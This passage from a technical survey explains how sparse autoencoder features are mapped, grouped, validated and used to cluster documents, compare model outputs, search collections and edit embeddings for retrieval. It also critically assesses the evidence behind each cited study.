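HUMAP starts from UMAP's neighbour weights and turns them into probabilities for a random walk. For example, if a feature's four neighbours have weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the walk steps to them with probabilities 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Features that the walks frequently visit become landmarks, and only the landmarks appear on the next, coarser map. Further random walks determine each landmark's region of influence, which is the set of features it stands for. HUMAP treats two landmarks as similar if their regions overlap, and uses UMAP to draw the landmarks. A user can select a landmark and redraw its region in detail.

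One landmark in the punctuation and symbols area represented 20 features. When Marcílio-Jr and Eler redrew its region, it separated into programming tokens and symbols, list separators, and a group with placeholder markers such as "<<>>" and Java annotations such as "@Override". The "<<>>" markers may come from the labelling prompt, which put the same double angle brackets around each token that activated the feature. Several of the resulting descriptions mention the brackets as if they were part of the text, so some features may be neighbours on this map because the labeller made the same mistake about them.

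Concept Explorer also uses the size of a landmark's region to find rare concepts. But the regions come from the labels, so a small region means few other features have a similar description, and the feature might still fire often. The evidence for the system is a single use case, with no test of whether people find features faster or more reliably with it.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, argue against mapping every feature at once, because many features are of poor quality and squeezing them all into two dimensions distorts their neighbourhoods. Their tool starts from a list of concepts that the user cares about. One of their lists has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The tool embeds the concepts and the features' labels, and keeps the features whose label has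 a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a concept. It then places those features on the map using the features' own vectors, not their labels. They applied the tool to about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Next to the UMAP map, the tool shows a ball mapper graph. The ball mapper method picks some features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, so that every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. Because the balls are drawn in the original space, the graph can show connections that the flat map has broken. In one example, a node contained three features about music albums. Two of them were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP did not preserve this closeness. Another node contained "sugar", "honey" and "bee", which connected the food features to the animal features.

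The two views can also differ in the larger patterns they show. For the everyday concepts, UMAP showed one dense mass in the early layers, two main clusters in the middle layers and a more connected arrangement later on. The ball mapper graph showed many smaller clusters in the middle layers. Yan and colleagues see these as detail that UMAP missed. They may be right, but the smaller clusters could also come from the tool's default setting, which shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features and so tends to break up large groups.

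Searching the feature labels for "fox" consistently returned features labelled as being about Fox News, but their nearest neighbour was "wolf". Either the labels were misleading or the directions partly reflected the word "fox" rather than the television channel. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic labels.

### Feature families

O'Neill and colleagues grouped the features of their paper-abstract SAEs by co-activation and did not need a flat map to do it. They were looking for feature families, each with a general parent and several more specific children. They used only features whose labels had scored well, and counted how often each pair fired on the same abstract. They then divided the count by how often one of the two features fired:

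$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{abstracts on which } i \text{ and } j \text{ both fire}}{\text{abstracts on which } i \text{ fires}}$$

Suppose that a "galaxies" feature fires on 10,000 abstracts, a "dwarf galaxies" feature on 500, and both on 400. The value is 400/500 = 0.8 when measured from dwarf galaxies and 400/10,000 = 0.04 when measured from galaxies. O'Neill and colleagues ignored values below 0.1, so only the link measured from the more specific feature would count.

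They built a maximum spanning tree from the remaining links, connecting the features through the strongest links without forming loops. They pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one and read off the families from the top down. Then they removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families, for three rounds in all.

A typical family had five to seven features. In the smallest astronomy SAE, children fired together with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other. This fits a hierarchy in which an abstract about galaxies is usually about one particular kind. In the largest machine-learning SAE, the ratio was only 1.2, so the hierarchy was weak. Depending on the SAE, 23% to 41% of the features belonged to a family that GPT-4o could describe well enough to predict when its members fired.

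Features can also co-activate because they share a subject. Features for "telescope" and "galaxy" might fire together because astronomers write about both, though neither is a kind of the other. The spanning tree would still link them and make the one that fired more often the parent.

### Several features for one concept

Grouping features into a family assumes that each child feature represents a separate idea. But an SAE may divide a continuous concept among several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's vectors for these concepts lay along curves or curved surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. The days of the week, for example, formed a loop. When the researchers gradually moved the model's vector from the average for Wednesday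 to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the next tokens changed smoothly. This suggests that the model also uses the positions between the two days.

An SAE could represent such a curve with a few features that are all active along its whole length, at levels that vary with position. It could also divide the curve among features that each respond to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant features covering overlapping stretches. When the curve represented calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit of the year, which fired every tenth year, and others for the decade.

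A tight group of points labelled "1970s", "1980s" and "years ending in 4" may represent a single concept of the year in the model that the SAE has split into several features. A different SAE might split it differently and produce a different number of points. This is another reason not to treat the area of a cluster as a measure of how much the model knows about a subject. Hussein and colleagues, for instance, found many programming features on their map, but the SAE may have divided programming more finely than other subjects.

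The pieces of one concept may also fail to form a cluster. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tested which measures of similarity put the nine features back into the right groups. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, and so did the correlation between activation strengths. Two measures worked best. One was the probability that one feature fires given that the other does. The other came from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

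$$\log p(s) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \text{constant}$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of a pattern of active and silent features, and *s*ᵢ is +1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is silent. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between features *i* and *j* after accounting for all the others. If *J*ᵢⱼ is positive, the two features tend to fire together, and if it is negative, each tends to be silent when the other fires.

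Either sign of *J* can indicate that two features belong to the same concept. The Monday and Thursday features seldom fire together, so a simple co-activation map may separate them. But if they fire together even less often than their frequencies would predict, *J* is strongly negative, and a researcher who groups features by the absolute value of *J* can still put them together. The conditional probability may have worked in the test because the SAEs' features overlapped along the curves. Nine features are a small sample, so the result shows that decoder directions can miss these groups, but not how often they do.

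Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a whole SAE, without specifying which concepts to look for. They again found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call this kind of grouping unreliable, because features that respond to several things make the pattern of connections less clear.

### Checking a map

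The most direct check is to count how many true neighbours remain neighbours on the map, as de Bodt and colleagues did. If 3 of the France feature's 10 nearest features are also among its 10 nearest on the map, its overlap is 0.3. The average over all features, *Q*, needs a correction for chance. With *n* features and *k* neighbours, a random map would score *c* = *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, so the corrected score is

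$$R = \frac{Q - c}{1 - c}$$

On a map of 201 selected features with *k* = 10, *c* is 10/200 = 0.05, and the correction reduces an average overlap of 0.30 to 0.25/0.95 ≈ 0.26. On a map of 16,384 features with the same *k*, *c* is 0.0006 and the correction hardly changes the overlap. Goodfire, Marcílio-Jr and Eler, and Yan and colleagues don't report an overlap for their maps, so readers can't tell how far to trust the neighbourhoods.

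An average overlap can hide regions that the map represents poorly. To find them, a researcher can colour each point by its own overlap, or use a measure such as the one in *FADEx* (2026), which is below 1 where the map has shrunk a neighbourhood and above 1 where it has stretched one. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) provides software for exploring such distortions on the map itself.

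UMAP also uses random numbers, so it helps to draw the map several times with different seeds. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two maps of the same fibre-tract data, both drawn with the default settings. A second class lies between two pieces of the first on one map but not on the other. A researcher who draws ten maps of SAE features might find "Belgium" among the ten points nearest to "France" on nine of them, but "wine regions" on only three. They would then need to check that the original distances support the link between "France" and "wine regions" before relying on it. Changing *k*, say from 15 to 50, tests whether a cluster depends on that setting.

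Agreement between UMAP runs is not enough to show that a group of features is meaningful, because UMAP may exaggerate the same small differences every time. Changing UMAP's seed also leaves the SAE unchanged, so it can't show whether the group depends on how that SAE happened to divide a concept. To test that, the researcher has to train a second SAE and look for the group there.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a cluster has a common subject or only seems to. Suppose 60 of 2,000 features have labels about food, and 12 of these are in one cluster of 20. By chance, a cluster of that size would contain 20 × 60/2,000 = 0.6 of them on average. The researcher shuffles the labels among the features 1,000 times and each time records the highest number of food labels in any cluster, because they noticed the original cluster after looking at all of them. If no shuffle gives more than 6, chance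 is a poor explanation for the 12.

The clusters in this test should come from the original space, since de Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering the points of a two-dimensional map. The test also makes sense only if the labels were not used to form the clusters. On a map like Concept Explorer's, food features are close together because their labels are similar, so the real labels would do better than the shuffled ones even if every label were wrong.

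Ghanadian and colleagues used their map only for exploration. To measure how well topics were separated, they averaged the activations for posts about each topic and for unrelated posts, then computed the cosine distance between the two averages. This avoids UMAP's distortions, but it measures how distinctly the model represents posts about, say, a financial crisis, whereas the map shows whether the features most active on those posts have similar decoder directions. A topic could have a large cosine distance and still have its features scattered across the map.

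## Reading a collection of documents through its features

The points on a map can also be documents, and features can then help explain why a group of documents lies together. A researcher can compare the labelled SAE features that fire on each document, instead of having to read the documents to find out what they have in common.

### From a region to a label

To label a region of a document map, a researcher first ranks the features by how much more often they fire on documents inside the region than outside it. For example, in a map of 1,000 documents with a distinct region of 100, a "cooking instructions" feature might fire on 60 of the documents inside the region and 45 of the 900 outside it, which is 60% against 5%, a difference of 55 percentage points. A feature for English text might fire on 98% inside and 96% outside. It ranks much lower because the difference is only 2 points,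 even though it fires on more of the region's documents. The researcher then reads some of the documents that activate the top features and writes a label such as "recipes".

The researcher should then test the label on documents that weren't used to write it, because with tens of thousands of features, some will be more frequent in any group of documents by chance. The researcher can set aside some documents at the start, assign them to regions later, and check whether someone who sees only the label can tell which of them belong to the region it describes. The regions should again come from clustering the original vectors, not the map.

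Latent Scope also lets users start from a feature and find the documents that match it. According to enjalot, the search bar in version 0.6 does this, and can also select a cluster or find similar documents. If a user filters the collection of jokes by the cattle feature, the matching jokes might all be in one cluster, or they might be scattered among farm jokes, food jokes and puns, in which case the feature picks out something that the clusters don't.

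### Clustering by subject or by style

At ICML 2026, Jiang and colleagues presented SAE embeddings as a way to cluster documents, compare datasets, find correlations and search. Their reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, with Goodfire's SAE for layer 50. An SAE embedding keeps only each feature's highest activation in a document, so one word can be enough to give the document a feature, and longer documents have more chances to activate any given feature.

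For clustering, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature fires on a document. They measure the similarity of two documents by dividing the number of features that fire on both by the number that fire on at least one. They can also restrict the comparison to features whose labels match a phrase. In one test, they clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems using the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". One cluster contained solutions with words like "First" and "Then", another had connectors like "so" and "since", and a third had direct calculations. Ordinary text embeddings grouped the same solutions by what the problems were about, such as money, time or counting objects, and so did an embedding model given an instruction to group them by reasoning style.

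To test the cluster descriptions, a language model used them to assign each solution to a cluster. It put 55% to 75% of the solutions back in their SAE cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for the ordinary embeddings. Guessing would give about 33%. The test used the same solutions that had formed the clusters, so it shows that the descriptions fit those solutions, but not that they would fit new ones.

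Jiang and colleagues found no choice of features that reproduced the sentiment or emotion labels people had given to tweets. Ordinary embeddings also failed. One possible reason is that every feature counts equally. If the SAE has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness before they separate sadness from surprise.

The best features for grouping documents may also differ from the best ones for describing the groups. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) found this on three collections when they used SAE features for topic modelling, which estimates how much of each topic a document contains. Their system estimates these amounts from all the features, then describes the topics with a separate set of features.

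### Clusters and interpretable dimensions

Features can place a document in several groups, whereas clustering puts it in only one. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, measured how closely features and clusters agree. They trained a small autoencoder that compresses a text embedding into 16 bits, about six of which are on for a typical document. They applied it to 127,600 news items and also divided the same embeddings into 32, 64 or 256 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.

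They then asked how much uncertainty about a bit remains once the cluster is known. For a bit *B* and cluster *C*, this is

$$\frac{H(B \mid C)}{H(B)}$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the cluster determines the bit and 1 if it gives no information about it. For example, if a bit is on for half of all documents, its entropy is 1. If there are two equal clusters and the bit is on for 89% of one and 11% of the other, the remaining entropy is 0.5, so the ratio is also 0.5.

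Averaged over the 16 bits, the remaining uncertainty was 0.58 with 32 clusters and 0.49 with 256, so even the finest clustering left about half of it. To test the other direction, Iacus and Qi took the documents that have three chosen bits all on. In the median case, 6 of the 32 clusters were enough to cover 80% of these documents, compared with about 21 for a random set. The clusters and the bits are clearly associated, but neither can replace the other.

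In one comparison by Iacus and Qi, a single bit separated American football from other sports, including baseball. They compared two groups of news items that had the same values on 15 bits and different values on the sixteenth. At least 97% of the items in each group were about sports. The words "touchdown" or "quarterback" appeared in 46% of the items with the sixteenth bit on and 2% of those with it off, while "home run" or "inning" appeared in 1% and 24%, respectively.

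Iacus and Qi also tested some of their findings on new documents. They trained another encoder on 111,000 texts from several collections and looked at a group of tweets about airlines. In this group, 71% of the tweets with a certain bit off were negative, compared with 39% of those with it on. When they ran 6,000 new texts from the same collections through the encoder without retraining it, the figures were 68% and 40%. This is good evidence that the difference holds for texts of the same kind, but not that it would hold for other sources.

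The bits are much broader than most SAE features, since each is on for more than a third of the news items. A narrow feature, such as one for a particular football club, might fit inside a single cluster. Retraining the encoder changes which documents activate a bit, so the bits are one of several possible descriptions of the collection.

### Comparing two collections

The method for explaining a region also works for comparing whole datasets. Jiang and colleagues first tested it on datasets with known differences, comparing film descriptions of one genre with those of other genres, and chatbot responses in a particular tone with ordinary ones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 instead read the datasets directly and described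 the main difference, its descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

They then compared the responses of ten leading chatbots to 1,000 prompts. For each of three models, they looked for features that appeared more often in its responses than in those of any other model. A language model relabelled the top 200 features and summarised them in up to ten hypotheses, which a language-model judge checked against every response. The judge found that Grok-4's rate of asking for more context was 46 percentage points higher than that of GPT-5, the next highest.

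The two baselines used a language model to list the differences between responses to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered those differences. The SAE's hypotheses had larger differences between models on average. But the clustering baseline did just as well at finding one of Grok-4's most distinctive habits, ending with an invitation to continue. It found that Grok-4 did this 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, and the SAE method found almost the same difference.

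The SAE method was also cheaper, measured by the number of tokens the models processed to produce the hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna, the model it was built from | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

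This is the source of the claim that SAE embeddings cost 2 to 8 times less than labelling with a language model. The saving is largest when the researcher compares many models, because the reader processes each response once and the researcher can reuse the result in every comparison. The figure excludes the cost of training the SAE and writing its original labels, which Goodfire had already paid.

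Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, challenged the advantage in quality. They improved the clustering baseline and tested both methods' hypotheses on 500 prompts that neither had used. They also objected to scoring a hypothesis by its difference in frequency. If *f* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and *a* is the share of those on which the expected model shows it more, a comparable score is

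$$d = f(2a - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report frequency (*f*) and accuracy (*a*) separately, to distinguish rare but reliable differences from common ones that are barely better than chance.

On these measures the two methods did about equally well, but the SAE method's hypotheses were more literal. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols used to draw such tables. In another comparison, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave responses averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, and only the baseline detected this difference.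 The SAE method may still be worth using for its lower cost and for details of wording, but there is little evidence that it produces better hypotheses than a good language-model baseline.

### Features that occur together

Features can also reveal odd patterns within one collection, for example that the French texts all contain emojis. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that fire on the same documents more often than chance would predict. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

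$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of documents on which feature *i* fires, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share on which both features fire. For example, in a collection of 1,000 documents, a "Croatian" feature might fire on 20, an "emoji" feature on 50, and both on 10. If the two were unrelated, they would be expected to fire together on 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 document, so they fire together ten times as often as expected. With logarithms to base 10, the numerator is log 10 = 1, the denominator is −log 0.01 = 2, and the NPMI is 0.5.

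NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only ever fire together. Unlike simple overlap, it corrects for how common each feature is. Two features that each fire on 800 of the 1,000 documents, and together on 640, overlap by 80% but have an NPMI of 0. However, two features that fire only on the same single document score 1, so high scores for very rare features mean little.

Most pairs of features with a high NPMI are unsurprising, like "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only the pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings. Some of the remaining pairs are still misleading, because a wrong label can make two features for the same thing look unrelated.

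To test the method, they planted 10 generated texts with an unusual combination among 990 texts from the Pile, a large public collection. The combinations were Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered all of them. A language model that read the 1,000 texts and listed correlations was unreliable, and its answers changed when the texts were reordered. In a larger test with ten batches of 1,000 texts, 1% of them planted, it found the baseball combination in all ten batches and the Croatian combination in only one.

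The test was somewhat easier than real use, since the researchers knew which pairs to look for and identified them by keywords such as "Slavic" and "slang". Someone without this knowledge would have to notice the pairs in the list of candidates, and 65,536 features make over two billion possible pairs. The result also depends on the model and SAE used to read the documents. With a 16,000-feature SAE for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the method recovered none of the combinations, probably because the SAE often lacked the necessary features. None of its feature labels mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic".

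On 5,000 real internet comments, features for offensive language fired together with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer features fired together with software features, reflecting posts from the StackExchange forums. A language-model judge confirmed that the SAE's pairs were more strongly correlated than the baselines' pairs.

### Searching by property

Ordinary text embeddings are good at finding documents about a subject, but less good at finding documents with a property, such as a hesitant tone. Jiang and colleagues search for properties by choosing features whose labels match the query and ranking documents by a weighted sum of those features' activations. They do not edit the query's embedding.

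They tested it on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries per collection. A language model judged which texts were relevant. They measured performance by mean average precision. For each relevant text in the ranking, this measure takes the share of texts up to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant texts and they rank first and fourth, the score is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The strongest baseline used OpenAI embeddings and example phrases that a language model wrote for each query.

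| Collection | OpenAI embeddings with example phrases | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chat responses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The Pile | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The SAE was clearly better than the baseline on three collections, about equal on two and worse on one. Combining the two rankings usually gave the best results, which suggests that the two methods find different texts. For a query about a model stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text *about* corrupted memory, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating "de la peur". But for prompts asking for a joke, the SAE scored 0.44 and the baseline 0.86.

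### From the documents back to a model

These findings describe documents as the reader model represents them. When the documents are another model's outputs or training data, a pattern in them suggests a hypothesis about that model, but the features are still the reader model's. The methods also can't detect a pattern that doesn't appear in the text. Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on a model trained to assume that its user was female, and neither found the assumption because the model never expressed it in the collected responses.

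A correlation in training data does not always affect the model trained on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied this without SAEs, in models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether a model relied on such a pattern, they edited sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured how the prediction changed. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data.

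Jiang and colleagues partly carried out such a test on Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They applied their correlation method to 10,000 examples from its fine-tuning data. Features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with features for "hope" in the responses. When they read the examples, they found that many responses to maths prompts contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had not found this pattern.

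They compared subsets of the data to find which properties of a prompt went with the phrase, and identified five candidates. They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties, such as whether the problem had several parts or included a character. Tulu-3 used the phrase most when a problem had both. It also used the phrase on some coding problems of this kind, so its use had spread beyond maths. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used the phrase.

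Changing the prompts gives causal evidence about which prompts trigger the phrase in Tulu-3. The evidence that the model learned it from these examples is strong but indirect, since the two fine-tuned models also differ in the rest of their training. A direct test would be to remove the phrase from the data and retrain Tulu-3. The experiment also doesn't show how Tulu-3 produces the phrase internally, because the SAE features came from the reader and nobody changed a feature inside Tulu-3.

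## Editing a text embedding and judging the edit

Once a researcher has labelled the features of a text embedding, they can edit the embedding by changing one feature. No later layers process the edited vector, so to see an effect the researcher has to pass it to another system, such as a search engine or a separate decoder that turns vectors back into text.

### Three ways to edit a vector

Lee compared three kinds of edit in Prism and used Contra to turn the edited vectors back into text. The simplest, addition, uses the steering formula *x*′ = *x* + α*d*ⱼ. Lee found that it reliably produces strong edits but often changes the rest of the text too. Features that often occur together may have overlapping directions, so a strong push towards "mentions of the US government" could also move the vector towards "discussion of economics".

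The second method runs the embedding through the SAE, sets the chosen feature to a new value *v*, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error, so that the edit keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lee expected cleaner edits from this, because the SAE has learned to separate overlapping features. But the decoder only adds up directions, so the result is

$$x' = \hat{x} + (v - z_j)\,d_j + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (v - z_j)\,d_j$$

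This is the same as addition with α = *v* − *z*ⱼ. In the earlier example with France at 2 and wine at 1, setting wine to 3 and decoding gives (1.2, 3.4, 2.4), and adding back the error gives (1.3, 3.4, 2.3). Adding twice the wine direction to the original vector, (1.3, 2.2, 0.7), gives the same result. If one method produces cleaner text, the cause must be the step size or an implementation detail.

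Lee's third method, feature gradients, deals with a different problem. If the researcher runs an edited vector through the encoder again, the activations usually differ from the intended ones, partly because the encoder doesn't look for a feature along exactly the direction that the decoder adds. In one of the SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.57. Lee starts from the result of addition and then adjusts the vector in 500 small steps to reduce

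$$\lVert E(x') - t \rVert^2$$

where *E* is the encoder and *t* is the list of activations the researcher wants. Ideally, *t* has the chosen feature at its new value and all the others unchanged. In Lee's published code, however, the target seems to be the activations of the *unedited* text. If so, the later steps partly undo the addition, and the text may stay closer to the original simply because the edit is weaker.

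O'Neill and colleagues tested a similar method that adjusts the activations instead of the vector. Over ten steps, the mismatch with the target shrank when they switched on a random inactive feature, but not when they switched off an active one.

Lee applied all three edits to a short passage about research into software for thinking, using a feature labelled "Nautical terms and situations".

| Edit | From the first sentence | From the second sentence |
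|---|---|---|
| None | "the future of knowledge representation" | "become clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" |
| Addition | "the development of shipboard knowledge" | "make more fragile and colorful vessels" |
| Setting the activation | "human knowledge and navigating under sail" | "become more proficient and more brilliant navigators" |
| Feature gradients | "the development of maritime exploration" | "become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

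The last edit keeps the most of the original wording. If the nautical feature was inactive on the passage and Lee used the same strength throughout, the first two edits should have produced identical vectors, but their texts differ. All three edits also changed the writer from "I" to "she" or "her". An edit with a feature for randomness also made this change, so the nautical feature is probably not the cause. Contra might make the change even without an edit, which Lee could check by decoding the original vector.

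These are curated examples, and Lee describes the project as a proof of concept. After making hundreds of edits, Lee had the impression that addition works best for broad properties such as topic or style, and feature gradients for narrow ones such as a particular word or number. Lee did not test this systematically. Lee also thought that asking a larger language model to edit the text still worked better in general.

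### Why an edit changes the ranking

In a search engine, the effect of an edit follows from simple arithmetic. If *q* is the query's vector, *y* is a document's vector and all vectors have length 1, the document's score after an edit is proportional to

$$(q + \alpha d)\cdot y = q\cdot y + \alpha\,(d\cdot y)$$

The exact cosine similarity also requires dividing by the length of the edited query, but that length is the same for every document and doesn't affect their order. Suppose a query scores 0.80 on document A and 0.74 on document B, and the added direction scores 0.05 on A and 0.40 on B. After a step of α = 0.3, A scores 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.815 and B scores 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.86, so B moves ahead. The order flips once α exceeds 0.06/0.35 ≈ 0.17, which is the gap between the documents' original scores divided by the gap between their scores on the added direction.

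This calculation does not depend on what the feature means. A random direction will also reorder documents if the step is large enough, so a change in the ranking is no evidence that the label is right. A more informative test is whether the promoted documents contain the concept and still answer the rest of the query. The evaluation should also compare the edit with rewriting the query, since someone who wants fewer results about bridges can usually just change the words.

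### Steering a literature search

O'Neill and colleagues tested edits on 50 real research queries in machine learning and 50 in astronomy. For each query, they retrieved the ten most similar papers. They then switched off a random active feature, switched on a random inactive one, and searched again. They used only features whose labels had scored above 0.9, so the results apply to the best-labelled features.

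The researchers showed a language model both lists of papers and asked it to choose, from five options, which feature they had strengthened or weakened. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query's text to emphasise one concept and play down the other. To measure how much the query had changed, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings.

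At the same cosine similarity, the feature edits were easier to identify than the rewrites, with an advantage of about 20% at a similarity of 0.75. *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, the workshop version by Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, reports in its abstract that the advantage was about 10% and that the search results kept their overall quality. It isn't clear why the figures differ.

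This is reasonable evidence that the promoted papers were related to the label, since a random reordering would not help the judge pick the right option. It doesn't show that the papers were good examples of the concept, because the judge only had to tell it apart from four others.

The evidence about the rest of the query is weaker. If the added direction is perpendicular to the query, a similarity of 0.75 means the added vector is 88% as long as the query. A paper that matches only the new concept could then rank almost as high as one that matches only the original query. The strengths in the experiment went up to 5, while an active feature in the main SAEs had an average activation of 0.05 to 0.13. Many of the edits must therefore have been far outside the normal range.

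Comparing edits at equal cosine similarity may also favour feature edits. A researcher can make a feature edit as small as they like, but rewording a query can move its embedding even when the meaning stays almost the same. A fairer comparison would check whether each method's results still answer the original question.

O'Neill and colleagues also edited whole feature families, such as a general topic together with its subtopics. These edits were about as easy to identify as edits to single features, but they beat rewriting only when weakening the family. One explanation the researchers offer is that removing a topic means removing all its parts, whereas emphasising a topic doesn't require every subtopic to be active.

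### Removing one feature from a query

Shin and Kim tested the simplest use of a feature in search, switching it off. They encoded a query, set one feature to zero, decoded the result, and searched for the most similar Wikipedia sentences. For a query about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators, they switched off the "Industrial Safety" feature. The original top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about rule changes and permits moved up.

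Shin and Kim's other examples give the scores of the top five sentences before and after the edit. In one, the query was about someone breaking the record for the longest jump at the Olympic trials, and they switched off a feature for jumping. At least three of the new top five were about records in other events, such as the 400 metres, but a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell stayed in fourth place. The original top five scores were within 0.005 of each other, so even a small step in an unrelated direction might have reordered the sentences.

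The edit did not always preserve the rest of the query. For a query about a change in government policy on carbon tax credits, they switched off the "Climate Change Awareness" feature. Some of the new results were about tax or energy policy, but the third was about a change made after complaints about privacy, which matches little in the query beyond the idea of a change.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of decoding, because Shin and Kim did not add back the reconstruction error and apparently compared the edited query with the original one. Their SAE explains about 93% of the variance in the embeddings, but the remaining 7% could easily matter when the scores are so close. In all three examples with scores, the sentence that stayed in the top five scored higher after the edit, including the one about Mike Powell. Decoding may have removed parts of the query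 that the sentence didn't share. A search with the decoded but unedited query would separate the two effects.

Shin and Kim report four such queries. They give no overall score and don't compare the edits with rewriting the query. The results are consistent with the labels, but readers can't tell how often an edit works. For most of these queries, deleting a word or two would be an obvious alternative.

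### Tests with known relevant documents

The loss from decoding depends on the SAE. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained theirs specifically for search. They found that the rebuilt embeddings were almost as accurate as the originals, so decoding should disturb their rankings much less. They also changed feature activations to control the results, for example by favouring documents with a particular perspective. However, the accuracy result is for unedited embeddings, so it doesn't show how well a search still answers the query after someone has raised a feature.

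The most thorough test uses datasets in which people have already marked the relevant documents. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied the embedding model E5-large on seven such datasets, with tasks ranging from question answering to news search. They trained an SAE on queries, documents and three rewritten versions of each document: a summary, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers. For a new document, small networks estimate the embeddings of these versions, which gives the SAE more chances to find features that the document shares with a query.

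They first edited documents one pair at a time. For each query and document, they erased the part of the document's vector that lay along the directions of a set of features it shared with the query. This lowered the average similarity to the query on all seven datasets. When they instead kept only that part of the vector, the similarity rose. Features active on the document but not on the query had the opposite effect in both experiments.

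Much of this follows from geometry. For example, a query (1, 0) and a document (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Erasing the document's first coordinate, which it shares with the query, reduces the similarity to 0, while erasing the second instead raises it to 1. Features active on both texts will usually resemble the first coordinate, whatever their labels.

The more informative result is that these shared features affected the score more than the same number of features from an ordinary SAE. But even this comparison was a little uneven, because Cai and colleagues could choose the strongest shared features from a larger pool but had to use every feature found with the ordinary SAE.

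Their second experiment tests whether edits improve a search. They used 30% of the queries to find key features, which were active in both the query and the document more often when the document was relevant. They then multiplied these features' activations by a number between 0 and 2, in both queries and documents, and measured search performance on the other 70% of the queries. They compared the results with decoded but unedited vectors, which avoids the problem in Shin and Kim's examples, and with edits to an equal number of other features.

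Weakening the key features made search results worse on most datasets. Strengthening them maintained or improved the results, while strengthening the other features made the results worse. The exception was a collection of tweets, which may be too short and varied to share many key features.

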